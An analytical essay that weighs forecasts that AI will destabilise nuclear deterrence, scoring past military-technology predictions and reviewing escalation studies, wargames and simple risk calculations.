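Armed forces have only begun to use AI in their nuclear systems, so the claim that it will destabilise deterrence is largely a forecast. Some people make it very confidently. In the introduction to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the editors write that new technologies already affect stability so much that "the assumptions of rationality and deterrence no longer hold". Sceptics reply that experts have often predicted just as confidently that a technology would transform war, and have been wrong.

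The political scientists Sechser, Narang and Talmadge write in *Emerging Technologies and International Stability* that "very few technologies fundamentally reshape the dynamics of international conflict". They accept that nuclear weapons did, but think that most innovations have brought small improvements and that some came to nothing despite the hype. During the First World War, many people expected poison gas to change the nature of warfare, but it turned out to be less practical and less effective than high explosive, and easier to counter. Firearms did little for military power until armies worked out how to use them. Machine guns and barbed wire stopped offensives immediately, but armies soon countered them with tanks.

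The argument is that most predictions of a military transformation have failed, that the prediction about AI is of the same kind, and that it therefore deserves less confidence than its proponents have in it. This does not imply that AI will fail. How much less confidence it deserves depends on how often such predictions were wrong and on what they predicted. Anyone who expects AI to destabilise deterrence is making four forecasts: that engineers will make the technology work, that armed forces will adopt it, that it will change how they fight, and that this change will make nuclear war more likely. Forecasters could be good at predicting what engineers will build and still be bad at predicting wars.

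### Scoring the forecasts of the 1990s

The best systematic evidence suggests that forecasts of what engineers will build have been fairly accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about army technology in about 2020. The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army study project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored them from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each one. A forecast counted as true if a system of that kind had passed its tests anywhere in the world, was on sale, or was in use, even as an experiment.

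The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, while those about sensors, cyber operations and command systems averaged 0.87. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study that found a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Most military AI belongs with the sensors and command systems. The 1990s list includes swarms of armed drones and software that recognises targets automatically. The late arrival of laser weapons is therefore a poor reason to discount forecasts about AI software.

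But the test was easy. A forecast counted as correct if a single working system existed anywhere, even if no army bought it in numbers or gained anything from it. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, dropped statements too vague to score, and left out nuclear weapons and strategy. They did not count the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee, which they call a profound limitation. Forecasters do much worse when they are judged on timing. In a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti cite, only 14 per cent of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead came true near the predicted time, which for a forecast 20 years ahead meant within six years either way.

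In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018), of the Brookings Institution, compared his own forecasts with what had happened. In 2000 he had sorted 29 technologies by how much he expected them to improve by 2020. "Moderate" meant an improvement of perhaps 20 per cent at most, and "high" meant 50 to 100 per cent. "Revolutionary" meant that armed forces would be able to do important things on the battlefield that they could not attempt before.

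| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Forecasts that held | Revised in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate change | 19 | 17 | Radar and missiles raised to high |
| High change | 8 | 0 | Seven lowered to moderate, robotics raised to revolutionary |
| Revolutionary change | 2 | 2 | None |

He gave himself an A-minus, a generous grade given that 19 of his 29 forecasts were correct. Predicting moderate change for every technology would have got 24 right. That such a simple forecast would have beaten a careful expert is good evidence for the sceptics. But that forecast would have missed computer hardware, software and robotics, the three technologies that changed most, and military AI draws on all three.

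O'Hanlon's forecasts also helped to identify which technologies would be revolutionary. He predicted high or revolutionary change in ten technologies, and three of them turned out to be revolutionary, while none of the other 19 did. That is a rate of 30 per cent among the technologies he expected to advance quickly, compared with about 10 per cent across the whole list. The exact figures mean little, because the sample is tiny and he graded it himself. Still, counting jet fuel and armour among the technologies that failed to transform war makes the record look worse than it is, because few people expected them to.

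### Missile defence, networks and cyberattack

These scores measure technical progress. Individual cases are better evidence on whether a technology had the predicted effect on war.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative included plans for lasers and interceptors in orbit. Reagan conceded that the work might not be finished by the end of the century. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society judged that scientists would need a decade or more of research just to learn whether lasers and particle beams could defend against missiles. By the time the programme ended in 1993, the United States had spent about $30 billion on it and had put no weapons in orbit.

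In this case the technology failed. Interceptors launched from the ground and from ships can now hit some missiles, but in 2018 O'Hanlon still listed missile defence among the tasks that even very advanced militaries find hard. The programme still affected nuclear politics. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all their ballistic missiles, but the talks collapsed because Reagan refused to confine work on missile defence to the laboratory. The two leaders signed a narrower treaty the next year, so the damage was limited. But a sceptic who correctly predicted in 1983 that the shield would not work could still have been wrong to conclude that it would have no effect on nuclear politics.

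Forecasts of networked warfare had the opposite problem. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment concluded that the world was probably entering a "revolution in military affairs", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*. Supporters of this idea argued that vehicles, rockets and other equipment were starting to improve about as quickly as computers. Some thought light vehicles moving at up to 200 kilometres an hour could replace heavy tanks, because sensor networks would help the light vehicles survive. In 2000 the Pentagon published *Joint Vision 2020*, which promised "full spectrum dominance", meaning superiority in every kind of military operation.

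The networks mostly worked. A retired Army logistician told O'Hanlon that American forces in the 1991 Gulf War did not know where anything was half the time, and that they were much better at this by 2003. They took Baghdad in three weeks that year, then spent most of the next eight years fighting insurgents armed with rifles and home-made bombs, whom no sensor could reliably pick out at a distance. The fast, light vehicles never replaced the tank. The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020* calls the document "naive, shortsighted, and self-indulgent". This criticism is too harsh on the technology, but it is fair on the idea that the technology would bring dominance in every kind of war.

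Part of the forecast may have come true late. In Ukraine, cheap drones have let both armies see much of what moves near the front, as the enthusiasts of the 1990s imagined. But those enthusiasts pictured a networked army fighting one without a network. When both sides had drones, the front moved slowly for years. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* describes the change there as evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

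The third case is cyberattack. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that in a full-scale war with an equal opponent, American weapons might not fire, or might fire on American troops, and commanders might quickly lose trust in their information. In 2018 O'Hanlon thought that a country that built cyberattacks into its war plan might have dramatic success in the opening phase.

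Russia tried something like this in February 2022. About an hour before its invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. The attack worked but did not have the predicted effect. The Ukrainians found other ways to communicate, and the Russian advance on Kyiv failed. This is weak evidence about what AI could do, because the Defense Science Board had a different kind of war in mind and people planned the 2022 attacks. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023) argues that emerging technologies made Russia overconfident. If so, forecasts that overestimate a technology can themselves make war more likely.

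### Forecasts that were too cautious

Experts have also underestimated new weapons, including the two that matter most to nuclear deterrence. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, told Harry Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Later that year Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, told senators that a rocket with a range of 3,000 miles would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile 12 years later. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949.

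O'Hanlon's worst misses were of this kind. He expected robotics to improve quickly but not to transform what armed forces could do. He also failed to foresee how exposed armed forces would become to hackers, which he later thought might be the most important development of the period. He had examined technologies one by one, so he missed what drones could do once small computers, better sensors and the demands of two wars came together.

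Scholars who doubt that new technology is destabilising have sometimes also studied one technology at a time. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, thought that the essays Sechser and colleagues had collected for a journal in 2019 countered the dire predictions effectively, but objected that most of them took this approach, although armed forces will use several technologies together. This is a serious weakness where AI is concerned, because hardly anyone fears that image-recognition software will threaten a second strike unless it is combined with cheap radar satellites and missiles that can change course.

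AI researchers, who should have known most about their field, also got some forecasts badly wrong. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. They gave a 50 per cent chance that within 43.4 years, or by late 2059, AI would routinely and autonomously devise and prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. They expected AI to take 33.8 years, until about 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students.

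In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human score was 90. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

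The proof does not quite meet the survey's milestone, because Bernhard Riemann chose the problem and Alpöge guided the search. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the problem was far harder than almost anything in a top journal, and the proof came 33 years before the date the survey gave for ordinary publishable theorems.

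The researchers had not ruled out faster progress. They thought success by 2059 was as likely as failure, and only 31 of them answered that question. Their answers also depended on the wording. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, reports that researchers were asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Those asked how long it would take for the chance of this to reach 50 per cent typically said 40 years, while those asked for the chance of it happening within 40 years typically said 30 per cent. More than half of the respondents also thought that they disagreed little with the typical researcher, although respondents' predictions varied enormously.

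The same researchers were too optimistic about robots. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker within 5.6 years, but no robot could do that by about the start of 2022, when the time was up. Together with Kott and Perconti's scores, this suggests that forecasts are more likely to come true on time or early for software than for machines that move or hit things. If that holds for military AI, programs that find launchers in satellite images could arrive sooner than sceptics expect, while the missiles and underwater drones needed to act on those images could take longer.

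AI has a long history of disappointment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes waves of enthusiasm since the 1950s, most of which ended in "winters" when hopes faded. But Horowitz points out that people tend to stop calling something AI once a computer can do it, as happened with chess. That makes the field's record look worse than it is, because people remember its failures better than its successes.

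It is harder to judge how far the mathematical results apply to war. They are strong evidence that AI can become very capable decades before experts expect it to. But a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas checking that a program has found every Chinese launcher would mean starting a war. The results are therefore better evidence of how good the software might become than of whether a president would act on its output.

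### What should a poor record change?

A poor record is a reason to be less confident in any particular forecast, including the forecast that little will change. Leahy and Bush made that forecast and were wrong.

Suppose that ten new military technologies each have a 10 per cent chance of being revolutionary in O'Hanlon's sense, roughly the rate on his list. A sceptic would be right to doubt each of them. But if they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them is revolutionary is

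1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

In practice, the revolutions would not be independent of one another. All three of O'Hanlon's depended on cheaper computing, so revolutions may come in groups or not at all. The next group could depend on AI in the same way, and the average discount would then suit AI poorly.

The discount should also grow with each step of the forecast. The evidence supports only a small discount for forecasts of what software will be able to do. The discount should be larger for forecasts about weapons, and largest for forecasts about the effect on war, because that effect depends so much on what enemies and leaders do (see "When new weapons changed the risk of escalation, what did it depend on?").

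Imagine a forecaster who gives AI a 90 per cent chance of reliably recognising mobile launchers by 2040. If it can, she puts the chance that a state also has weapons able to reach them in time at 50 per cent. If both are true, she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its leader would be confident enough to strike first in a severe crisis. The chance that all three conditions hold is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 9 per cent

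Even if the software were certain to work, the result would rise only to 10 per cent. Citing the Riemann hypothesis as proof that AI will soon threaten deterrence therefore addresses only the step that was already the least doubtful. The counter-argument is that very capable AI might also help to design the weapons and persuade the leader, which would raise the other two figures as well.

A 9 per cent chance of a first strike in a severe crisis would still frighten the opposing state. Discounting the forecast helps to settle an academic argument much more than it calms a rival, as with missile defence in the 1980s.

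Forecasters on both sides could make their claims easier to check. The prediction that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s can be checked because it gives a number and a date. The prediction that missile submarines will stay reliable for at least 20 years can be checked too, although navies may keep the answer secret. The statement that rationality and deterrence "no longer hold" is much harder to test. Nuclear-armed states have continued to deter one another since it was written, but the editors who wrote it could reply that the danger has still grown.

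## When new weapons changed the risk of escalation, what did it depend on?

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on many of their missiles, each able to hit a different target. Whether this made striking first more tempting depended on where the missiles were. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each, all in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would have to use all its missiles to destroy 50 silos. With ten per missile, it could destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. Missiles on submarines are not exposed to this kind of attack, because an attacker cannot hit a submarine it has not found. An essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences draws this contrast between vulnerable silos and apparently invulnerable submarines.

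Examples like this support the sceptics' second argument, that the same technology can steady one situation and unsettle another. The essays in a 2019 special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, edited by Sechser and colleagues, pointed to "multiple, conditional, and even contradictory effects". According to the editors, the size or direction of these effects depends on geography, the balance of power, military strategy and domestic politics, among other things. This argument would still apply if everyone knew exactly what a new weapon could do, so it does not rest on the poor record of forecasts.

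The conditions can also change after a weapon is in service, as Lieber and Press found with American submarine missiles. In 1985 the missiles' warheads would seldom have destroyed a hardened silo, so they were mainly useful for retaliation. By 2017 they were accurate enough to be good first-strike weapons, although the submarines were still hard to find.

### Does technology drive escalation or only transmit it?

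Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, asked whether new technology makes a war more likely to escalate once it has begun. The technology could give leaders a reason to escalate that they would not otherwise have. Or leaders may already want to escalate for political or military reasons, and the technology affects what they can do about it. In the second case, social scientists would call the technology an intervening variable, because it passes on pressure that began elsewhere and sometimes strengthens it.

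Timing helps to show whether new weapons or politics drives escalation. Plans to escalate should appear after the weapons if the weapons are the cause, but if politics is the cause, the plans may come first and leaders may then look for weapons to carry them out.

Talmadge built a framework for different types of escalation and tested it on three Cold War cases of new technology: nuclear weapons in NATO's early strategy, precision targeting, and the targeting of command systems. Many people at the time thought these technologies were dangerous, so a weak effect on escalation in these cases is more informative than one in three randomly chosen cases.

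The nuclear case concerns MC 48, a plan NATO approved in December 1954 to answer a Soviet attack in Europe with nuclear weapons from the start, even if Soviet forces had used none. NATO's members had agreed in 1952 to raise a much larger conventional army and then found that they could not afford it. In Talmadge's words, technologies and threats "moved in opposite directions". Her main evidence, as recounted in a review of her study by South Asian Voices, a website on South Asian security, is that the technology to carry out the plan was still rudimentary when NATO adopted it. By the time the technology was good enough, policymakers had become more cautious about escalating.

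This is good evidence that a new weapon does not determine its owner's strategy, but weaker evidence that technology had little effect, because Soviet weapons were improving too. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957 and could soon destroy American cities in reply to a nuclear attack. This change in technology gave NATO an obvious reason to become more cautious.

The effect of precision weapons on the risk of escalation could depend heavily on their targets. By the 1980s NATO wanted accurate conventional weapons that could hit Soviet reinforcements far behind the front, and in 1984 it adopted a plan for using them. NATO's commander in Europe, General Bernard Rogers, supported the plan partly because it would let the alliance hold out longer before turning to nuclear weapons. But the same weapons could also have hit Soviet nuclear-capable missiles and command posts in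 Eastern Europe, the kind of danger Posen described, and so might have led the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons sooner.

Sceptics have more trouble explaining away the targeting of command systems. Hermann writes that the Pershing II missiles in West Germany could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system. Still, their deployment was a political decision, which NATO made in 1979 mainly to answer new Soviet missiles and reassure European governments. In 1980 President Carter told his planners to pay more attention to Soviet leaders and command posts as targets. The missiles were later removed through another political decision, the 1987 treaty, which Hermann credits with improving crisis stability.

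Talmadge concludes that technology is "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation". As Grauer summarises it, new capabilities rarely created a reason to escalate on their own, but they could speed up pressures that came from political and military choices.

The main weakness of this evidence is that NATO and the Soviet Union never fought. The cases show what governments planned and bought in peacetime, but not what a leader would have done in the second week of a war, with radars failing and missile submarines going missing.

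### Kargil, Balakot and the limits of the Cold War cases

An article in South Asian Voices applies Talmadge's argument to India and Pakistan, which have fought each other since both acquired nuclear weapons. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops seized positions at Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. They followed an old plan, and Pakistan's aim of drawing international attention to Kashmir predated the two countries' nuclear weapons. The article takes this as a sign that technology did not cause the fighting.

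However, if Pakistan had the plan for years and carried it out only after the nuclear tests, the bomb may have made the operation seem safe enough to try. Nuclear weapons would then have been necessary for the operation but not its cause. This fits Talmadge's wording, but it gives technology a much larger role than "intervening" suggests.

In February 2019, after an attack on Indian police in Kashmir, India bombed a target at Balakot, inside Pakistan. Prime Minister Narendra Modi later lamented that India had not had the French Rafale fighter for the air battle that followed, but he had ordered the strike without it. By the conflict of May 2025 India had Rafales, and its attacks went deeper into Pakistan. Both times India wanted to punish Pakistan for an attack it blamed on Pakistan-based militants, but in 2025 better weapons gave it more options.

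South Asian Voices also doubts that the Cold War cases fully fit the region. India and Pakistan share a border, clash often and are very unequal in strength, so a modest improvement on one side may frighten the other more than it would have frightened Moscow or Washington. One of the website's examples is the *Arihant*, India's first submarine armed with nuclear missiles. A missile submarine is usually thought to reduce its owner's need to strike first, because it makes retaliation more secure. But Pakistan might see the *Arihant*, together with India's new air defences, as giving India the confidence to strike first.

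### Networks that invite attack

Several other contributors to the 2019 issue tried to identify which conditions matter. Schneider studied the effects of armed forces' dependence on computers. Her "capability/vulnerability paradox" is that the systems that make a force powerful can also make it worth attacking early. The danger is greatest when the force depends heavily on these systems and the enemy can disrupt them.

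A modern army might fight at a strength of 100 with its network and 30 without it, while a less modern rival fights at 80 with its network and 70 without. The modern army should win if both networks survive, but lose badly if the rival disables its network first. The rival is therefore tempted to attack that network at the start of a war, and the modern army is tempted to attack first. An article from the Washington think tank CNAS (2016) warned that the United States might put itself in this position as its forces moved from being digitally enhanced to digitally dependent.

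The temptation to strike first depends on how the network is built. If the modern army had enough backups to fight at 90 after an attack, neither side would gain much by going first. As Grauer explains, Schneider expects crises to be unstable when either side relies on a centralised, vulnerable network and more stable when both sides use dispersed, robust ones. Russia's attack on Ukraine's satellite modems in 2022 fits this, since Ukrainian forces found other ways to communicate. This suggests that military AI running in a few large data centres would be a more tempting target than AI running on each vehicle.

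### Who gains when both sides invest?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in the same issue whether extra investment helps attackers or defenders. According to Grauer, their mathematical models suggest that investment in cyber weapons would favour attackers at first and defenders later. They thought that drone swarms might follow the same pattern but that precision-guided missiles would mostly keep favouring attackers.

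A simple calculation shows how the advantage could switch. Suppose a command network contains 100 software flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find a share *x* of them independently. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed:

100 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

If the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds, the last bracket becomes (1 − *x*/2), and the result looks very different.

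| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

In the middle column, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, then help the defender. In the right-hand column, they help the attacker throughout. AI that finds flaws could therefore make nuclear command networks safer or more exposed, depending largely on how quickly their owners repair them. Old military systems are slow to change, partly because engineers have to test each change carefully. The calculation also makes the defender's position look better than it is, since an attacker may need only one usable flaw.

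### When the aircraft has no crew

The most direct experiment on a new weapon and escalation is Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), which examined what happens after an enemy shoots down a drone. Many scholars expect drones to make war more likely because leaders can use them without risking a crew. Lin-Greenberg suspected that having no crew aboard would also make retaliation milder.

Two real incidents suggest that escalation may depend on whether an aircraft has a crew. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone in its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the incidents also differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg designed a wargame that varied only whether the aircraft had a crew.

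He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre during a dispute between two invented countries, Dakastan and Katunia. In the scenario, Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

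None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes on Katunia. They preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. The three teams that had lost a crew all recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

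The discussions suggest why. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, unlike those who had lost a crew. But both groups mostly debated how to deter the next attack without starting a war, so anger was probably not the main influence.

The game had no live opponent and nothing at stake, and the players were American military personnel, who might respond differently from elected leaders or officers in other countries. The drone was a remotely piloted aircraft on a reconnaissance flight, and the scenario did not involve nuclear weapons. A drone following a missile submarine would raise a different problem, because the danger of escalation would come from the submarine's owner, who would have no reason to be calmer just because the drone had no crew.

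In a further wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that restraint by the side that loses a drone may also encourage the other side to shoot down more of them. If losing a crewed aircraft carried a 30 per cent risk of serious escalation and losing a drone carried 5 per cent, seven drone losses would together carry about the same risk as one crewed loss (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30 per cent). Whether drones make a long crisis safer therefore depends on how many more shootdowns their use leads to.

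### Does it matter who has the better weapons?

In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) objects that studies of this kind treat states as interchangeable. He compares technology to fire, which bakers and arsonists use for different ends. He argues that the United States and its allies want to preserve the present international order, so better weapons in their hands reinforce stability. But he thinks better weapons might tempt Russia and China, which want to change that order, to attack a neighbour. The United States might then intervene, and the war could turn nuclear.

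By Kroenig's argument, a technology can threaten strategic stability without affecting nuclear forces, as could landing craft that improved China's chances of taking Taiwan. He therefore wants democracies to keep their technological lead and deny military technology to Russia and China. As historical evidence, he cites a database of international crises, in which Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. He also notes that the United States did not use its military dominance after the Cold War to attack a nuclear-armed great power.

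Kroenig is right that intentions matter, and studies that leave them out miss a large part of the problem. But a rival has to guess at intentions and cannot be sure they will last. In the model of two states with 100 missiles each, B's decision depends on how likely B thinks an attack is, whatever A intends. Chinese military researchers already worry about American AI finding their missiles, and they are unlikely to be calmed by Kroenig saying he can hardly imagine an American attack. He also accepts that the United States and its allies might use force against regional powers such as North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and whose leaders would take little comfort from an American lead.

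Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 supports half of Kroenig's argument. In *False Sense of Supremacy*, Marina Favaro and Heather Williams argue that new technologies made Moscow overconfident before the war, much as he feared. But when the technologies failed to bring victory, Moscow relied more on nuclear weapons and threats, and Favaro and Williams think it might do so even more after the war if its conventional forces are weakened. If so, keeping Russia technologically behind could make it less likely to start a war but more likely to make nuclear threats during one.

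They conclude that the risk comes more from how technologies affect leaders' beliefs than from the technologies themselves. The argument that new weapons made Russia's leaders overconfident is plausible but hard to prove. Russia had taken Crimea almost without fighting in 2014, and its leaders badly misjudged how hard Ukrainians would resist. Either could have led them to expect a quick victory, even if they had no faith in new weapons.

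Agreements between rivals can also change how a technology affects the risk of escalation. Two essays in the 2019 issue, on hypersonic gliders and on the 3D printing of nuclear-weapon components, argued that states could reduce the danger by agreeing to well-designed limits or accepting monitoring. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, adds that new technologies are more likely to strengthen defences if they spread alongside arms control that limits the qualities of weapons rather than their numbers. Such arms control is difficult with AI because inspectors can measure a missile's range more easily than they can predict what a targeting program will do.

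### Trust in AI and confidence in a second strike

Horowitz applies conditional reasoning directly to nuclear forces in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He expects the effect of an AI system to depend partly on the gap between how well it works and how well its users think it works, and he describes three stages:

- In the automation-bias period, people trust the system more than it deserves. A warning crew might accept a false alarm, or leaders might take risks in a crisis because they think AI can track the enemy's missiles.
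- In the trust-gap period, the system has improved but disappointed users ignore it. A crew might dismiss software that has correctly recognised a false alarm. Horowitz's historical example is the Union army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals distrusted repeating rifles that already worked.
- In the calibrated period, experience has brought trust into line with performance, and both errors become less likely.

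The same program could therefore be dangerous one year and useful another without any change to its code. Horowitz thinks the first of the three stages is the most dangerous for strategic stability. He accepts that not every technology goes through all three, and that a little distrust of a missile-warning system can be healthy.

His model fits some uses of AI better than others. Drone operators can learn how far to trust their software because they see its results every day. Nuclear warning crews may never fully calibrate their trust, because they can learn how often their software raises false alarms but not how often it would miss a real attack. Frequent updates add to the problem, since a new version may arrive just as crews have learned to judge the old one.

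Horowitz's other condition, which underlies his prediction about escalation at machine speed, is how confident a state is in its second strike. A state that fears a disarming strike may accept a less reliable system that acts faster or is harder to destroy. He notes that senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in the core of the nuclear system. In 2016, for instance, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted people aboard the new B-21. Russia, which has less confidence in its conventional forces, has pursued a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation relatively tempting too.

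Russia is an awkward example because it has about as many deployed warheads as the United States and keeps some on submarines. If it still doubts its second strike, the condition depends on what leaders feel rather than on what their forces could do, so outsiders would find it hard to measure in advance. Horowitz also suggests that authoritarian governments may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers. Russia and North Korea are authoritarian and also worried about their weaknesses, so we cannot tell from their behaviour which reason matters more. India would be a better test because it is a democracy with a small, new fleet of missile submarines.

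The largest nuclear powers ought to be confident in their ability to retaliate. *The End of MAD*, an ongoing series of studies led by the political scientist Charles Glaser, suggests that American prospects of limiting the damage from nuclear retaliation are "poor and declining". But Acton observes in *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that states generally make pessimistic assumptions about the survival of their own nuclear forces and optimistic ones about their adversaries'. A state may therefore lack confidence in a force that its rival considers secure.

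AI can also weaken the confidence that Horowitz's prediction depends on. If China thinks American AI is getting better at finding its launchers, it will be less sure of its second strike and, by his reasoning, will take more risks with AI in its own forces. Those risks would alarm Washington. A state that is confident in its second strike today may therefore become less so as AI improves.

### Why an intervening factor can still be decisive

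Acton agrees with Talmadge that politics would almost certainly be the main reason for two nuclear-armed states to go to war. But he argues that once they were fighting, doctrine and technology "could be pivotal in driving escalation".

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a technology can add substantial risk even if it rarely causes escalation alone. Suppose that 2 in every 100 wars between nuclear-armed states would turn nuclear with today's weapons, and that faster targeting of command posts would raise this to 10. Politics would have started all 100 wars and created the pressure to escalate, but 8 of the 10 nuclear wars would not have turned nuclear without the faster targeting.

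Most of this research also looks at one weapon at a time, which Grauer criticised and which Lin-Greenberg (2023), in *Evaluating Escalation*, calls a "siloed approach". The 2019 essays are hard to combine anyway, because they use "strategic stability" in different senses. A treaty on hypersonic gliders might stop an arms race and remove a reason to strike first, but the remaining gliders could still cause escalation once a war has begun. Grauer asks whether that would count as stable, and the essays give no common answer.

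Three Cold War cases, all involving the same two alliances, are too few to show how often technology matters, but they do refute the claim that dangerous weapons inevitably produce dangerous strategies. Conditions in a particular rivalry could still make escalation more likely. The United States and China each depend on networks that the other could attack, they disagree about Taiwan, and China doubts that its missiles would survive an attack. By the sceptics' own reasoning, AI is more likely to destabilise that relationship than the one between, say, the United States and France.

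Acton gives a practical reason to work on technology and doctrine even if politics matters more. Persuading a state to change its war plans or choose less escalatory weapons is hard, but he thinks it is much easier than reshaping international politics. The United States and China may not settle their dispute over Taiwan for decades, but either could decide much sooner to add backups to its own command network or keep its targeting software away from the other's network.

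## Does the Cold War record carry over to AI?

Nuclear deterrence has survived hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles, missile submarines, multiple warheads, missile defence, precision weapons, cyberattacks and drones. Sceptics infer that it will probably survive AI too. This follows only if the record shows that the danger was low, and if whatever kept it low keeps working once armed forces rely on AI.

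Eight technologies are too few to support much generalisation. If each had carried a 31 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all eight without one. The list refutes the idea that new weapons usually cause nuclear war, but it shows little else. Counting years instead of technologies gives a tighter limit on the risk.

### What 77 years of survival can rule out

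At least two states have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and in those 77 years nobody has used one in war. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war was the same every year, *r*, and that one year's outcome did not affect the next. The chance of 77 years without a nuclear war is then (1 − *r*)⁷⁷. By convention, statisticians reject a value of *r* at 95 per cent confidence if it would give the actual record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value they could not reject comes from

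(1 − *r*)⁷⁷ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3.8 per cent a year

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 2% |
| 1% | 46% | 22% |
| 2% | 21% | 40% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 62% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is easily consistent with a yearly risk of 1 per cent, which would mean a better than one-in-five chance of nuclear war by 2051. The record is still some evidence for a lower risk. Someone who in 1949 thought yearly risks of 0.1 and 2 per cent equally likely should by now be about 81 per cent confident in the lower one.

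Data on wars in general show that a quiet period proves little. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulates the wars of 1823–2003 with a model in which the risk never changes. Most of the simulated histories contain a stretch at least as peaceful as the decades after 1940, so the "long peace" could have occurred without a special cause such as nuclear deterrence. The model gives a 43 per cent chance of a war as deadly in battle as the Second World War in any century. But large wars are so rare that the same method could easily miss a real decline in the risk.

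The assumption of a constant risk is false. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects forecasts from autumn 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. One prediction market gave an 11 per cent chance of a hostile nuclear detonation within two months. Of two forecasting groups, Samotsvety gave a 16 per cent chance of a Russian detonation in Ukraine within a year, and Good Judgment gave 5 per cent six weeks later. No such detonation occurred, but that doesn't show that any of the forecasts was wrong.

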